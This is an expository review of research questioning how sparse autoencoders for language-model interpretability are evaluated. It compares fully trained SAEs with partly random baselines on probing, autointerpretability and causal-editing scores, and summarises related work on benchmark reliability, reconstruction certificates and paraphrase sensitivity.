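Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data, for which they knew the true concepts. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the concepts and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them, with strengths that varied around 1. In one version, every concept was equally common. In the other, the most common concepts appeared in about 6% of the vectors and the rarest in about three in a million, because concepts in real networks also differ greatly in frequency. The SAEs had 3,200 concepts with about 20 active at a time, to match the data.

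When all concepts were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true concepts. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input allows fewer other solutions.

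With unequal frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true concepts, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These percentages overstate the failure, because the most common 8% of concepts supply about 55% of all concept activity, and the most common 43% supply about 99%. But they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true concepts.

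The artificial concepts occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real networks. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data with correlated concepts and hierarchies of general and specific ones. Korznikov and colleagues used this data to train SAEs with 20 active concepts. TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine between a true concept and its closest learned direction was 0.64. BatchTopK explained 80%, but its average cosine was only 0.32.

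### Three partly random SAEs

Nobody knows the true concepts of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines. An SAE's encoder determines when each concept is active, and its decoder holds the concept directions.

| Baseline | Random part | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | The concept directions | The encoder |
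| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen Encoder | The encoder weights, and so the pattern each concept responds to | The activation thresholds and the concept directions |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder came from observing that most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions were still close to their random starts after 5% of the steps in ordinary training. By then, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Directions don't always stay close to their starts. When Noël (2026) trained a TopK SAE on the same language model in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, the median cosine between a direction and its start fell to 0.23.

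A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start can also still move considerably towards a true concept. If $r$ is the random start and $f$ is a true concept perpendicular to it, the direction $0.8r+0.6f$ is within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, nearly every concept is almost perpendicular to a random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any direction in the dictionary being able to reach a given concept is below $10^{-315}$, but this rules out only directions that point exactly at the concept, not those with a cosine of about 0.6 with it.

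### How close the baselines come

The main experiments used layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 concepts. Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability with a text version of the autointerpretability score. GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen concepts, then used each description to predict whether the concept was active on 100 other texts, half of which activated it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

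Sparse probing tests whether one or a few concepts can predict a label, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. It selects the concepts whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the label, and trains a linear classifier on those concepts alone. If a concept is active on 70% of French texts and 10% of an equal number of non-French texts, using it to detect French is 80% accurate.

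The score for causal editing comes from RAVEL (2024), which tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For the sentence "Paris is in France", the test replaces some of the concept values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. A trained mask selects which concepts to replace, so the edit can involve many concepts. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. If an edit changes the country in 70% of cases and preserves the other attributes in 80%, it scores 0.75. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, because it never changes the country and always preserves the other attributes.

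The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, and the Soft-Frozen version scored 0.88. The table shows the other results for BatchTopK with 160 active concepts, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one concept | Probing, five concepts | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
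| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each score. That baseline scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. No single baseline did that well on every score. The Frozen Decoder came close on probing, but its edits were only slightly better than doing nothing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder edited as well as the trained SAE but scored 0.13 lower on probing with five concepts.

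Korznikov and colleagues also tested JumpReLU SAEs, layer 19 of the same Gemma model and a layer of Llama 3 8B. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-concept probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so the claim that the baselines "match" them is too strong. Each SAE was run only three times, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality. The editing scores on Llama and the later Gemma layer are close because even the trained SAEs did hardly better than an edit that does nothing. They scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

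### Why random directions can score well

Probing picks the best of 73,728 concepts for each label. Suppose a label corresponds to one direction in a space of 100 dimensions. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with it, but the best of 73,728 random directions reaches about 0.4. In 2,304 dimensions, the best would reach only 0.09. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the effective number of dimensions is probably far smaller than 2,304.

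The parts that remain trainable also adapt. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a concept is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore learn to recognise French text, even if the direction it uses to rebuild the activation is random. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter test for these two scores. It had the lowest accuracy on single-concept probing, and only about 30% of its concepts had an interpretability score above 0.7.

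Tightening the limit on the Soft-Frozen Decoder had little effect on its probing and editing scores. When the required cosine similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, while the variance explained fell more, from 0.79 to 0.69.

An SAE may find interpretable concepts even in a language model that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs learned about as many interpretable concepts from language models with random weights as from trained ones. This is probably because even a random network passes on information about which words are in its input.

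High scores on these tests therefore do not show that an SAE has found the concepts a network uses, though the concepts may still be meaningful. For example, a Soft-Frozen concept that responds only to expressions of time may detect them well, because its encoder was free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the gap between its result and theirs for each score.

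They offer less evidence about vision models. On CLIP, they compared images that activated rare concepts in trained SAEs with images that did so in SAEs with random weights. Some trained concepts were clearer in layers 3 and 9, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Looking for tests that random concepts fail

Some of the small gaps may reflect imprecise tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the standard evaluations five times on one SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Two single-concept probing results had to differ by 0.035 to be reliably different, more than the gap between the fully trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder. Using 113 datasets instead of five reduced this threshold to 0.004.

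Chanin also found that probing scores partly reflect the quality of an SAE. Among 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data, those with directions closer to the true concepts generally scored higher. The rank correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 for labels involving concepts the SAEs could be expected to learn. However, the test was too easy to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 concepts per label, nearly all the SAEs recognised single true concepts with over 99% accuracy, although their average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

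Noël tested the Soft-Frozen baseline with a different score, which measures how much the model's next-word predictions change when a concept is removed. Relative to the size of the change in the activations, removing a trained concept had 2.10 times the effect of removing one from an untrained SAE, but 1.19 times the effect of removing a Soft-Frozen one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). The test therefore only narrowly separates trained from Soft-Frozen concepts. Noël attributes most of the advantage over untrained SAEs to the encoder.

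Comparisons of this kind also depend on details that papers often omit. Researchers usually remove a concept at the token where it is most active, but that token differs between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, and for any two of them, the most active token was the same for only 13.9% of concepts. Correcting for the size of the change can reverse a result. For the rarest tenth of concepts in one trained SAE, removal had 0.68 times the effect of removing random concepts before the correction and 1.69 times after it.

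A much sharper separation comes from Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, which studies the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained SAEs from different random starts and matched their concepts by direction. The test removes a concept from one SAE and, separately, its match from another, and compares the resulting changes in the network's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$. A pair passes if

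$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over the test images. If the match produces the same change at half the strength, the pair just passes. Between 12% and 70% of trained pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When the second SAE had frozen random directions, none did.

Random directions had almost no chance of passing. The best of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given concept, so removing it has a very different effect from removing the concept. Even Soft-Frozen SAEs would probably fail, because two directions with different random starts could reach a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other if both moved as far as possible towards the same concept. It is more informative that 30% to 88% of the trained pairs failed too. This adds to the evidence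 that separate training runs find different concepts, and shows that even matched concepts can have different effects on the network.

### Certifying the reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, seek a mathematical guarantee for the SAE as a whole. They replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and use the result to bound the original model's expected loss on new text:

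$$R(M)\le R(h)+\varepsilon+\Delta\eta.$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's loss, and $R(h)$ is its loss when it receives reconstructions from a fixed pool of concepts. The average difference in loss between the original activations and the full SAE's reconstructions is $\varepsilon$. The last term covers texts that need a concept outside the pool, where $\eta$ is the fraction of such texts and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss.

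For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the three measured terms were 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, or about 7.2 in total. Allowing for chance in a sample of 10,000 short texts raised the bound to 7.9 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 17.0 bits for this model. They obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B.

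This standard is lenient. Layer 24 of Llama also passed, even though the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same in only 47% of cases. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the reconstructions were so inaccurate that no amount of test data could have produced an informative certificate.

In another experiment, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal randomly reassigned the coefficients to other concepts, without changing how many were active or how strongly. The loss gap grew much larger, so the reconstruction depends on matching each coefficient to its own direction. Shuffling would probably also hurt a Frozen Decoder SAE, because its encoder learns to work with its particular set of random directions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that a dictionary nobody can interpret could be just as sensitive to shuffling. Their certificate concerns the faithfulness of the whole reconstruction, not the meaning of any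 single concept.

### Concepts that disappear in a paraphrase

Even a meaningful concept is of limited use if rewording the input deactivates it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often a concept that is active on a text remains active on a paraphrase, and calls this probability the concept's sensitivity.

Small changes in scores near the cutoff can change which concepts a TopK SAE keeps. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring concepts, and three concepts have scores of 2.0, 1.1 and 1.0. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 2.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the third concept replaces the second, although neither score has changed much. In GPT-2, concepts closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, while those farthest from it dropped out in 0.6%.

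The problem mainly affected rare concepts, which Huang and colleagues define as active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs. Raising the number of active concepts from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction but lowered the rare concepts' average sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.50. Changing the dictionary size between 3,072 and 12,288 concepts made a difference of only about two percentage points. An SAE's reconstruction error can therefore improve while its rare concepts become less reliable.

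Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps a text's active concepts ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. The penalty raised the sensitivity of rare concepts in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts they had not used to choose the method. The change was much smaller on other language models, with a gain of 1.7 percentage points on Qwen 2.5 and a loss of 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B.

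Sensitivity alone doesn't show that a concept tracks meaning, since a concept active on every text would score perfectly. The repaired SAE's concepts stayed active more often on true paraphrases, with retention rising from 0.690 to 0.755, but they also became more active on paraphrases of unrelated texts. The gap between the two grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so most of the gain was not specific to the text's meaning.
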